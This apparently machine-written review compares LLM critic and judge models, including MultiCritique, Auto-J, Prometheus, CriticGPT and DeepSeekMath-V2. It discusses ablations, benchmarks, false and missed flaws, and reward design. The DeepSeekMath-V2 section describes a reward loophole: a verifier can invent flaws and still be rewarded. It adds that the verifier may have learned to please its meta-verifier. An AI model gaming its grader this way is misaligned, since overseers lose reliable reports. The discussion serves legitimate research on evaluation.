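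GPT-4 wrote MultiCritique's final training critiques, drafted CriticEval's references and graded the results. Most of the rival judges also learned from GPT-4, so any advantage from this wouldn't be unique to MultiCritique. But a critique's layout could also affect GPT-4's ratings. Auto-J's developers suspected that GPT-4 had given too much weight to their judge's clear layout, and a list with labelled fields is even clearer.

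GPT-4 rated MultiCritique's critiques almost 2 points higher than those of Auto-J, its nearest rival among the trained judges. MultiCritique's lead was much smaller in the pass rate for maths and code revisions, which doesn't depend on GPT-4's opinion. Its critiques led to a pass rate of 19.26 per cent, compared with 18.78 for the retrained Prometheus and 17.69 for both Auto-J and untuned Llama 3.

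This could mean that GPT-4 overrates MultiCritique's critiques, but the pass rate is also hard to improve. The models that *CRITICEVAL* tested as revisers reached average pass rates of 14.44 per cent with no critique, 13.01 per cent with their own critiques and 43.66 per cent with the reference critiques. Many critiques that earn a higher rating from GPT-4 may still miss the one error that makes an answer wrong.

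### Whether the other judges had a fair test

Lan and colleagues retrained Prometheus for the comparison because the released model needs a rubric and a reference answer, which neither benchmark supplies. The retrained version writes both itself. The results show how well Prometheus's data works in MultiCritique's setting, but provide little evidence of how well the released model performs when a user supplies a rubric.

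The cut-off for CriticBench may have put Prometheus at a further disadvantage. MultiCritique's critic accepts answers it scores at least 7 out of 10, whereas Prometheus accepts anything it scores above 2 out of 5. A 3 out of 5 is equivalent to 5.5 out of 10, so Prometheus accepts answers it rates as mediocre, which lowers its recall of wrong answers. A cut-off of 4 would have been closer to MultiCritique's, but Lan and colleagues don't report how it would have changed the results.

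The retrained Prometheus and the InternLM2-7B model trained on the Feedback Collection have identical critique ratings and pass rates, which suggests that they are the same model. Yet the retrained Prometheus has a higher correlation (0.38 against 0.33) and F1 (54.25 against 49.76 per cent), with no explanation for the difference.

Themis was mismatched with CriticEval in a different way, because it rates one aspect of a text at a time, whereas CriticEval asks for the overall quality of a response. It also had no training on maths or code, which make up four of the nine tasks. Lan and colleagues don't say which aspect or definition they gave Themis. Its critiques were especially unhelpful for revision. On the five tasks other than maths and code, GPT-4 gave the revised responses an average of 2.63. This isn't surprising, because Themis learned to justify ratings rather than suggest improvements.

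The ranking of Themis and Auto-J depends on the test. In the Peking team's own experiments, Themis had more than twice Auto-J's average correlation with human ratings. On CriticEval the two score almost the same, and on CriticBench Auto-J scores 25 points higher, though that is close to what it would get by rejecting everything.

The comparison omits Auto-J's other main function, choosing between two responses. Lan and colleagues left out benchmarks for this task because their critic scores one response at a time. They argue that comparing two responses directly is easier than scoring each separately, so the test would be unfair to their critic. That is reasonable, but it leaves no evidence on whether MultiCritique or Auto-J is better at the task Auto-J's developers devoted most of their data to.

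Reward models are missing too, because they write no critiques and their scores are only relative. But neither reason rules out comparing their correlation with human scores, which *CRITICEVAL* had already measured. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model from the UltraFeedback team, had a correlation of 0.52, while UltraCM, the same team's critic of the same size, had 0.22. UltraRM ranked responses better than any of the six rival judges.

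### A later comparison

The six rival judges date from 2023 and 2024. Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) later tested several of them in *Praetor*, but not MultiCritique. Praetor is a judge with 7 billion parameters that can score one response or compare two, in English or Chinese, with or without criteria from the user. The team at Tianjin University trained it on about 947,000 judgements and 300,000 general examples, the latter to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

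The table shows results on four English test sets. FLASK and Feedback Bench measure the correlation between a judge's scores and the reference scores. The other two contain pairs of responses, and a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right response whichever one is shown first. CompassJudger-1 is a general-purpose judge from 2024, and the last three models have no special training as judges.

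| Judge | FLASK | Feedback Bench | Auto-J's pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J (13B) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 54.6% | 36.1% |
| Themis (8B) | 0.47 | 0.68 | | |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 47.3% | 35.2% |
| CompassJudger-1 (7B) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 55.5% | 49.2% |
| Praetor (7B) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 55.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 40.8% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 41.2% | 35.4% |
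| GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 59.1% | 48.6% |

Auto-J and Themis again perform almost equally when they score single responses. On FLASK, both are far behind two general models about the size of Themis. As in Lan and colleagues' tests, the older judges' training didn't keep them ahead of newer general models. Even Praetor only ties with untuned Llama 3.1 on FLASK.

The scoring scale may have held Auto-J back. Leng and colleagues used tests with five-point scales and report that Auto-J and CritiqueLLM can only give scores out of ten. This mismatch affects the gap between their scores and the reference scores more than the correlations, which the team describes as normal. Auto-J also cannot follow the separate criteria in FLASK.

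Auto-J does much better on its own pairs. It scores 54.6 per cent, very close to the 55.0 per cent its developers reported and only 1.3 points below Praetor, a judge with a newer starting model and far more training data. Untuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 score only about 41 per cent. Training on pairs in both orders, which Auto-J introduced and Praetor copied, is probably a large part of the reason. When Leng and colleagues removed the reversed pairs from Praetor's training data, its average agreement with the correct labels on pairs fell from 65.7 to 60.7 per cent, while its scoring of single responses hardly changed.

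Auto-J loses its advantage on JudgeBench, where it is level with untuned Llama 3.1 and 13 points behind Praetor. Prometheus's results also vary by benchmark, with the highest score on Feedback Bench, which its own developers built, and one of the lowest on FLASK. Praetor's best correlation, 0.88, is also on a test set built by its own team, so it needs to be read with caution, as do MultiCritique's results on CriticEval.

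Leng and colleagues also had human evaluators compare the text of critiques on 100 examples. The evaluators preferred Praetor's critiques to ChatGPT's 39 times and ChatGPT's 23 times, with 38 ties. Against GPT-4o, Praetor had 34 wins, 34 ties and 32 losses. When three other models revised their answers using Praetor's critiques, their average scores rose by 0.22 to 0.31 points, but the team doesn't report how much the scores would have risen without a critique. The evaluators didn't read any critiques by Auto-J or Themis, so this experiment doesn't test whether Praetor writes better ones.

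## Which parts of the supervision make the difference?

MultiCritique's data produced a better critic than older datasets did from the same starting model, but it differs from them in many ways. To find out which differences matter, Lan and colleagues ran ablations, retraining the critic with one part of the supervision removed or replaced. The ablations below concern SFT, and the results come from CriticEval unless stated otherwise.

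Most of the effects are small, and some may be due to chance. The same SFT settings gave a correlation with human scores of 0.639 in one experiment and 0.582 in another, so a gap of a few hundredths between two critics may mean little by itself.

### One teacher or four

To test whether training on flaw lists from four models works better than training on lists from one, the team trained five critics. Four each learned from a different model's lists, and the fifth learned from the lists after GPT-4 had merged them. All five also learned from the task descriptions, criteria and references that GPT-4 had written.

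The single models' critiques had no scores, because GPT-4 wrote a score only after merging the critiques. To teach all five critics to score responses, the team gave them the same set of about 1,600 complete examples (5 per cent of the dataset), each with a merged flaw list, a summary and a score.

| Source of the flaw lists | Correlation with human scores | GPT-4's rating of critiques | Maths and code revisions that pass | GPT-4's rating of other revisions |
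|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.597 | 5.17 | 20.92% | 6.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 | 5.07 | 18.39% | 5.87 |
| Claude-1-instant | 0.568 | 5.01 | 19.00% | 5.79 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.573 | 4.89 | 17.74% | 5.81 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.547 | 4.84 | 17.52% | 5.82 |
| UltraFeedback, for comparison | 0.530 | 4.42 | 15.81% | 3.54 |

The merged lists came first on every measure, so their advantage is less likely to be pure luck. But using GPT-4 as the only teacher gave most of the gain over UltraFeedback, raising the correlation by 0.056, compared with 0.068 for the merged lists. Even InternLM2-20B's lists did better than UltraFeedback, whose critiques came from GPT-4.

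Most of the lead must therefore come from what the five critics share, such as the queries, responses, list format or criteria. The shared examples may also have narrowed the differences between teachers, because every critic learned from some merged lists.

Lan and colleagues write that the other three models are all better teachers than Claude-1-instant, but their figures don't support this. Claude's lists gave better results than InternLM2-20B's on three of the four measures and Qwen's on two. Claude comes last only on the rating of revisions, by 0.02 points.

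The experiment also suggests that a critic needs few examples to learn to score. The critic trained on merged lists had scores in only about 1,600 examples, yet its correlation of 0.597 is slightly higher than the 0.582 of the main SFT critic, which had a score in every example. GPT-4 rated the merged-list critic's critiques lower, at 5.17 compared with 5.71. That gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst sources of flaw lists, perhaps because the merged-list critic had little practice at writing the closing summary.

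A developer on a small budget could use GPT-4's lists and skip most of the checking and merging, with little loss at this stage. Anyone who plans to add reinforcement learning would still need the checks, because they produce the penalties used to build preference pairs.

### The task description, criteria and reference

The team also removed the task description, the criteria and the reference, first one at a time and then all together.

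| Removed | Correlation with human scores | GPT-4's rating of critiques | Maths and code revisions that pass | GPT-4's rating of other revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.582 | 5.71 | 19.33% | 5.78 |
| Task description | 0.550 | 5.12 | 18.72% | 5.73 |
| Criteria | 0.573 | 5.46 | 19.12% | 6.17 |
| Reference | 0.577 | 5.21 | 16.42% | 5.74 |
| All three | 0.571 | 5.12 | 13.86% | 5.73 |

Critiques clearly got worse without the task description, criteria and reference, at least as GPT-4 rates them. The effect on scoring is harder to interpret. Removing only the task description lowered the correlation by 0.031, but removing all three lowered it by only 0.010. One possible reason is that criteria and a reference do harm when the critic has misread the query, and the description prevents some misreadings. The difference could also be due to chance.

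Removing the criteria raised the rating of revisions from 5.78 to 6.17. Lan and colleagues suggest that criteria may have side effects on revisions and leave the cause to future work. Criteria can prompt complaints that the user wouldn't share, as they did with Auto-J's trip plan, and acting on many of these may spoil a response that needed only one correction. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote all the rated revisions, so the effect might differ with another model.

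A developer who wants critiques only for revising ordinary text might therefore do better without criteria.

Removing the references had its largest effect on maths and code revisions, whose pass rate fell from 19.33 to 16.42 per cent, even though the team had left the references for maths and code empty. The team doesn't explain this. The empty references may have been limited to questions from the dedicated maths and code datasets. The general datasets also contain some maths and code, so the critic may have learned from those examples to solve a problem before criticising an answer. The measure may also be unreliable, as the team says when discussing reinforcement learning.

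The critic trained without any of the three parts had a pass rate of 13.86 per cent, slightly below the 14.48 per cent for the model before any critic training. But GPT-4 rated the trained critic's text much higher, at 5.12 compared with 3.73.

Before building the dataset, the team ran a pilot study with prompted rather than trained models. Four small models critiqued and revised 1,280 responses, and a reward model scored the revisions. The original responses averaged −0.11. Revisions averaged 0.085 when the models had the task description, criteria and reference, 0.076 without the description, 0.029 without the reference and −0.005 with none of the three. More than half of the improvement therefore occurred without any of them. The reference mattered more than the description in the pilot, probably because GPT-4 had written the reference for the models, whereas a trained critic has to write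 its own. The pilot didn't test removing the criteria alone.

For scoring, how often these parts count in the training loss may matter more than whether they are included. In the team's comparison of SFT settings, counting them every time instead of one time in six lowered the correlation by 0.064, about six times the drop from leaving them out. The team didn't try a share below one in six, although the results suggested that a lower share might work better.

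Even the critic trained without any of the three had a higher correlation than the one trained on UltraFeedback (0.571 against 0.530). So neither the merging nor the extra information explains most of MultiCritique's lead in scoring. Other possible explanations include the choice of queries, the realistic mix of responses and the list format. Nobody has tested the format directly, for example by rewriting the same flaws as free-form paragraphs and training a critic on those.

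### How much data, and what kind of responses

Lan and colleagues trained separate critics on critiques of low-, medium- and high-quality responses, and compared them with critics trained on all three. The mixed data worked better in most cases, which supports collecting responses of different quality.

They also varied the number of examples, starting from 1,000. For most sizes, their data gave better results than the same number of shorter examples from the older datasets.

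The levelling-off beyond about 12,000 examples was in the correlation with human scores on CriticEval and the accuracy of verdicts on CriticBench. The team doesn't show whether the critiques themselves kept improving. Since about 1,600 scored examples were enough for a correlation of 0.597, scoring may level off early while the critic is still learning to describe flaws. Stopping at 12,000 may therefore be too early for a developer who cares about what the critiques say.

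### Transfer to maths and code

To test whether critics can judge kinds of response they weren't trained on, the team removed the maths and code examples from the dataset. The table shows F1 on CriticBench.

| Training | Maths | Code | Common sense | Symbolic reasoning | Algorithmic tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.46 | 63.97 | 48.26 | 42.63 | 37.21 | 53.98 |
| Full dataset | 88.56 | 78.37 | 62.13 | 57.02 | 57.35 | 73.72 |
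| Without maths and code | 88.44 | 77.63 | 60.42 | 55.02 | 45.91 | 71.68 |

The critic did almost as well on maths and code when it was trained without critiques of either. F1 fell most on algorithmic tasks, by more than 11 points, and the team doesn't discuss this drop.

The starting model differs from the one in the main experiments. Its results match those of InternLM2.5-7B-Chat, a newer model, in another of the team's tables, although that table lists four of the five task results in a different order. This model probably knew a good deal of maths already. Training on other subjects may have taught it to use that knowledge to judge answers, or simply to reject more of them. Its overall F1 before training was well below the 68.1 per cent that a judge gets by rejecting everything, so rejecting more answers could by itself have raised the score considerably. The test also covers only verdicts,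 so it doesn't show that the critic can explain a mistake in a proof or a program without training on that subject.

Adding critique data to a general training set had little effect on the model's other abilities. Its average score on 18 standard benchmarks rose from 55.23 to 55.43. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 26.77 to 29.80, while its score on one coding benchmark fell from 16.07 to 12.95. The team also reports an average relative gain of 9.43 per cent on AlpacaEval and a harder version of it, where scores rose by 3.9 and 0.5 points respectively. F1 on CriticBench rose from 38.80 to 71.60, so a developer can apparently train one model as both a critic and a general assistant.

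### Does it help more to locate a flaw or to explain it?

Lan and colleagues always kept all five ACU fields, so their ablations can't show which fields matter. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) compares two elements that closely resemble the location and description fields.

GPT-5.2 critiqued wrong solutions to logic puzzles and competition maths problems, written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It had a correct solution to each problem available. Each entry in a critique contained a short quotation from the wrong solution and a reason why that step was wrong. In one puzzle, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, GPT-5.2 quoted the line "Therefore, Liam must be a knave" and explained that Liam's statement has to be true, so he must be a knight.

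The team then put the critique in the prompt of a "teacher", which was the same small model that had written the solution. The teacher didn't write anything. The team fed it the wrong solution and recorded the probability that it gave to each token, first with the critique and then without it. For each token, the change is

Δ = log p(token, with the critique) − log p(token, without the critique).

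If the critique lowers the probability of a token from 0.5 to 0.3, Δ is about −0.51. A useful critique should make the teacher less likely to continue as the student did, so Δ should be negative just after the error. The team calls this correction. They also measured how much the teacher's whole set of predictions changed at each point. They call this localisation, because the change should be largest near the error.

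To compare solutions, they expressed both measures relative to the error-free parts of the same solution:

Z = (average just after the error − average after error-free sentences) / (standard deviation after error-free sentences).

For example, if the change averages 0.2 after error-free sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.3 after the error, Z is 1. The team also subtracted the effect of a critique written for a different problem, to control for the mere presence of a critique. They then repeated the test with the quotations alone and with the reasons alone.

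| Measure | Problems | Full critique | Quotations only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation (higher is better) | Logic puzzles | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Maths | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| | Harder maths | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Correction (more negative is better) | Logic puzzles | −0.62 | −0.16 | −0.47 |
| | Maths | −0.90 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| | Harder maths | −0.54 | −0.27 | −0.30 |

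Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the teacher learns where to react from the quotation and how to change from the reason. The first claim is well supported, since localisation hardly fell when they removed the reasons. The second is too simple for the maths problems, where correction seems to need both. When they compared full and shortened critiques of the same solutions, removing the quotations weakened correction by 0.39 on the easier maths and 0.27 on the harder maths. Removing the reasons weakened it by 0.44 and 0.32, only slightly more.

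The reasons given in the critiques mattered more with a larger teacher. Qwen3-8B showed clear correction with the full critique, but with quotations alone the effect almost disappeared on the harder maths problems (0.03) and reversed on the puzzles (0.21).

The effects also varied a lot between solutions. Even with the full critique, correction went in the expected direction in only 46 to 57 per cent of solutions, depending on the teacher and the type of problem. For localisation, the figure was 67 to 75 per cent. The average correction must therefore come largely from strong effects in some solutions.

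This experiment measured changes in probabilities, not whether a model wrote a better answer, and it didn't test criteria, severity labels or separate suggestions. For MultiCritique's format, it suggests that locating an error without describing it well is of limited use to a model that has to revise its judgement of a step.

Knowing the location of an error can be enough if the model can discard the error and everything after it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models reason in separate steps. When an answer was wrong, the model had to name the first faulty step. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, so the model didn't need an explanation of the error to continue from there.

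The team compared reasoning in separate, numbered steps with ordinary continuous reasoning, where the model quoted the faulty passage instead of giving a step number. They tested eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Both methods helped when the models had reliable information that their answers were wrong, but separate steps produced larger and more consistent gains. With separate steps, the models, especially the larger ones, also located their first error more accurately.

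Samanta and colleagues' result gives some support to MultiCritique's numbered sentences, which also let a critic cite a location without copying text. However, Samanta and colleagues changed how the models wrote their reasoning as well as how they referred to it, so adding tags to a finished response may help less.

Finding an error is often harder than correcting it. Tyen and colleagues (2024, cited in Samanta and colleagues) found that models were poor at locating mistakes in reasoning but could correct them once they had the location. The critique's explanation may matter less in some settings. Maniparambil and colleagues cite a study of planning problems in which trying again helped just as much regardless of what the critique contained.

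### Does writing the critique first improve the score?

MultiCritique's critic lists the flaws before it gives a score. Lan and colleagues don't report training a critic on the scores alone or with the score first, so the evidence that this order helps is only indirect. In the comparison of teachers, all five critics learned to score from the same examples, yet the scores from critics with better-rated critiques mostly correlated more closely with human scores. This would make sense if listing the flaws better leads to a better score. But when the team left out the revision check in reinforcement learning, the critiques got much worse and the scores hardly changed.

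*Through the Judge's Eyes*, a 2025 paper on training models to rate text, provides a more direct comparison. It reports that a model trained only on final ratings did worse on several tasks than the same model trained on reasoning followed by a rating. Overall, it did slightly worse than before this training. The paper's explanation is that a model judges less well when it can't reason first. Training on ratings alone may also have stopped the model from using reasoning it would otherwise have written, which would explain why it fell below its starting point.

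Maniparambil and colleagues cite several other studies in which models that check reasoning did better when they wrote an analysis before their verdict. This is plausible for maths, where a judge may have to work through the steps to tell whether an answer is right. For chatbot responses, Auto-J agreed with people as often without explanations as with them. On CriticBench, GPT-3.5 did much worse when it wrote an analysis first.

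The order of the explanation and score can matter even for a judge without special training. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a general model with 32 billion parameters to rate texts from 0 to 2. It started from an earlier team's instructions, which asked for an explanation and then a score, but the model agreed more closely with people when it gave the score first. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the result comes from one model on one task.

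Putting the score first also allowed generation to stop right after the score, which cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10 per judgement. MultiCritique's critic can't save time this way because its score comes last.

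## How often do critics report false flaws or miss real ones?

A critic can report a flaw that isn't there, which lowers its precision, or miss one that is, which lowers its recall.

Any measurement of a critic's precision or recall depends on somebody's list of the real flaws. The response about boiling eggs has three flaws: the cooking time is too short, the water should be cold, and "weak" should be "week". Suppose a critic reports the cooking time and the spelling, wrongly claims that boiled eggs don't keep for a week, and complains that there is no advice on peeling. If the remark about peeling is a nitpick, two of the critic's four reports are correct and it has found two of the three flaws, so its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 67 per cent. If the missing advice counts as a flaw, three of the four reports are correct and the critic has found three of the four flaws, so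 both figures are 75 per cent.

### Why critics find flaws in sound responses

An instruction to list the flaws, like MultiCritique's, implies that there are some. Critics also train mostly on flawed responses, so few of their training examples have an empty list of flaws.

Even a critic without this tendency would report mainly false flaws in good responses. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of flawed sentences and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound ones. For a response of 20 sentences, the average results are:

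| Flawed sentences | Real flaws reported | False flaws reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The critic is equally skilled in every row, and its precision falls only because there are fewer real flaws to find. If its mistakes are independent, it will return an empty list for a perfect response only about 12 per cent of the time. A test that uses only faulty responses will therefore overstate how trustworthy a critic is on good ones. A critic's precision will also fall as the models it reviews improve, even if its skill stays the same.

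### CriticGPT and planted bugs

To measure recall, researchers need to know a response's flaws before the critic reads it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) therefore used planted flaws. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. It quoted parts of the code and commented on each, which is similar to giving the location and description in an ACU.

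CriticGPT's training data came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although this wasn't strictly enforced. They then compared four critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one identified the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT against it with PPO.

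CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques of those bugs to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The team thinks the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

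A second test used naturally occurring bugs that a person had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

CriticGPT's critiques contained invented problems and nitpicks much more often than human critiques, but less often than critiques from ChatGPT prompted to do the same job. In one published sample, a function should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checks only that the path begins with that name, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT's critique flagged this security hole, but it also flagged the function for opening files as read-only, although the user hadn't asked to write to them.

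The contractors rated whether a critique contained at least one invented problem. Unlike precision, this measure penalises long critiques. If 10 per cent of a critic's comments are invented, a critique with two comments has a 19 per cent chance of containing an invented problem, and one with four has a 34 per cent chance. Since human critics made fewer comments, length may explain part of their advantage. Contractors also agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique included the planted bug, so the evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on misses.

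Training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. But critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, at least in automatic tests. The team suspects that contractors disagreed too often when they had no known bug to look for, and that this made the reward model less accurate.

### CriticGPT on responses rated flawless

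McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT responses that a human rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" responses without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

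CriticGPT evidently found real errors that people had overlooked. But in the other 76 per cent of cases, the problem it reported was false or too small to matter much, as expected when most of the responses are good. The gap between 24 and 6 per cent may also exaggerate how much the critiques helped, because the 24 per cent figure covers only responses in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the second raters apparently saw a more general sample.

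In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, because it couldn't spot the bugs. The team suspects it failed because they had sampled many programs to find suitable pairs but given the critic only one attempt at each program.

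### Trading completeness against false alarms

The more comments a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious. Its comments were more often right, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. The team therefore added a search method, force sampling beam search, that lets a developer choose the balance without retraining the critic:

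1. The program makes the critic begin a comment by inserting the marker that opens a quotation from the code. The critic writes four versions of the critique from there.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program adds another opening marker to each of these, which forces a further comment, and the critic again writes four continuations of each.
4. After four rounds there are 28 critiques. The program picks the one with the highest value of

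reward-model score + λ × (number of comments).

The developer sets λ, the amount added to a critique's score for each comment. Suppose a critique with two comments has a score of 1.5, and one with four comments has a score of 1.1. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the shorter critique wins. If λ is 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.3, so the longer one wins. The team tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five comments, and used the setting that averaged four for most of its results.

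At higher settings, critics found more of the serious problems but also reported more false ones. The team doesn't know which balance is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a new model at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

People working with the critic balanced finding real problems against reporting false ones better than the critic did alone at any search setting. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's but had fewer false problems. Filtering a critic's list may be a better use of a reviewer's time than searching for flaws from scratch.

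### Precision and recall for free text

CriticGPT's planted bugs provide a known answer for each piece of code. For ordinary responses, somebody has to write the list of real flaws. MetaCritique, the method in *The Critique of Critique*, uses a reference critique for this purpose, which is meant to be accurate and complete. GPT-4 writes the reference, breaks critiques into the smallest statements that make sense alone, and checks the statements one by one. The scores are

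precision = (correct statements in the critique) / (all statements in the critique)

recall = (reference statements that the critique covers) / (all statements in the reference).

Suppose a critique of the egg response reads, "Three minutes is too short, and the eggs need about ten. Boiled eggs don't keep for a week." It contains three statements, two of which are correct, so its precision is 67 per cent. If the reference has five statements and the critique covers two of them, its recall is 40 per cent.

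MetaCritique therefore counts omissions, which MultiCritique's penalties for faulty ACUs don't cover. But it gives every statement the same weight, so missing the undercooked yolks lowers recall by the same amount as missing the spelling mistake. Missing a flaw that GPT-4 left out of the reference also doesn't lower a critic's recall.

### Rewarding a verifier for real flaws

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) based part of the critic's reward on a check of the flaws it reported. The critic, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, summarises any problems and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0.

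At first the verifier earned its reward for following the required format and for matching the score that a mathematical expert had given the proof. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward for the score is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This has a loophole. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if it has invented the flaws. To close it, experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported flaws are false, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real and the score fits them. The verifier's reward then became

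R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. For a proof with one small gap and an expert score of 0.5, the reward works out as follows when the format is right:

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the gap and a false flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only a false flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
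| Reports no flaws | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the original reward, the first three analyses would all have earned 1.

The last row shows that the meta-verifier doesn't penalize missed flaws. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only R_score discourages misses, and it works best on serious errors. A verifier that gives a fatally flawed proof a 1 gets no reward. But if a proof has two small gaps and deserves 0.5, a verifier that reports only one but gives the right score still gets full reward.

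With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier was trained to get high ratings from that same model, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. The paper doesn't report how many real flaws the verifier missed before and after.

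Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on each proof to catch errors that a single analysis might miss. If one analysis has a 30 per cent chance of catching an error, eight independent analyses have a 94 per cent chance that at least one will. More analyses also produce more false flaws, so the meta-verifier makes several assessments of each analysis that reports a problem, and the team keeps the analysis if a majority of the assessments support it. A proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough valid analyses agree on that score, and it gets a 1 if no reported problem is upheld. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

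In the last two rounds of training, this procedure entirely replaced human scoring of new proofs. The team says the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements but gives no figures.

Repeated checking also worked well on 24 competition problems. The model checked its own proofs, and experts then assessed the best one for each problem. Every proof they accepted as a full solution had passed all 64 checks. The model needed special training to do this. An earlier version tended to call its own proofs correct when it wrote and assessed them in one go, even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws in them.

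### How well recent models locate cultural errors

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, covers errors that are much harder to define than errors in proofs. It has 1,050 responses, including stories, ideas and advice, for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story, set in Indonesia, uses the smell of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesians associate it with funerals and spirits.

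Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, separately marked cultural and linguistic errors in each response. Native speakers then reviewed the marks, and an error stayed in the dataset only if every reviewer agreed. This left 7,470 errors. The researchers asked ten models to find them. A model got credit for an error if the passage it marked overlapped enough with the one in the dataset.

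| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

More than half of the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reported matched nothing in the dataset, but some of these may be real because the dataset's list of errors isn't exhaustive. Reviewers accepted 84 to 93 per cent of the errors reported by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, depending on the country and language, but only 64 to 87 per cent of those reported by other native speakers. The newer models' precision may therefore be well above the figures in the table. However, the reviewers saw an explanation with each error, and a model's plausible explanation may have persuaded some of them.

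The evidence that models miss errors is stronger. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no model had a recall above 0.48. Among the six best models, recall ranged from 0.36 to 0.72 for language mistakes and from 0.19 to 0.31 for missing cultural context. Omissions are therefore hard for a critic to notice, as well as hard to attach to a sentence.

Giving Gemma 4 definitions and examples of each type of error raised its recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52. Giving it examples of only the simplest types lowered its recall for four of the five subtler types. Training CriticGPT on planted bugs had a similar effect. The examples a developer chooses for a critic probably also affect which errors it misses.

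### A check on GPT-6 Astra's error locations

A more recent model was better at locating reasoning errors, though on an easier test. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to review wrong solutions by two smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to difficult, mostly scientific questions. Without seeing the correct answers, Astra marked 3,197 errors and wrote a short repair for each one it could fix.

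The team then had another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, check a random sample of 48 cases. It confirmed Astra's location of the error in 42 (88 per cent) and its repair in 33 of those 42 (79 per cent). After adjusting for the number of errors from each model and set of questions, the team estimates these rates at 90 and 85 per cent.

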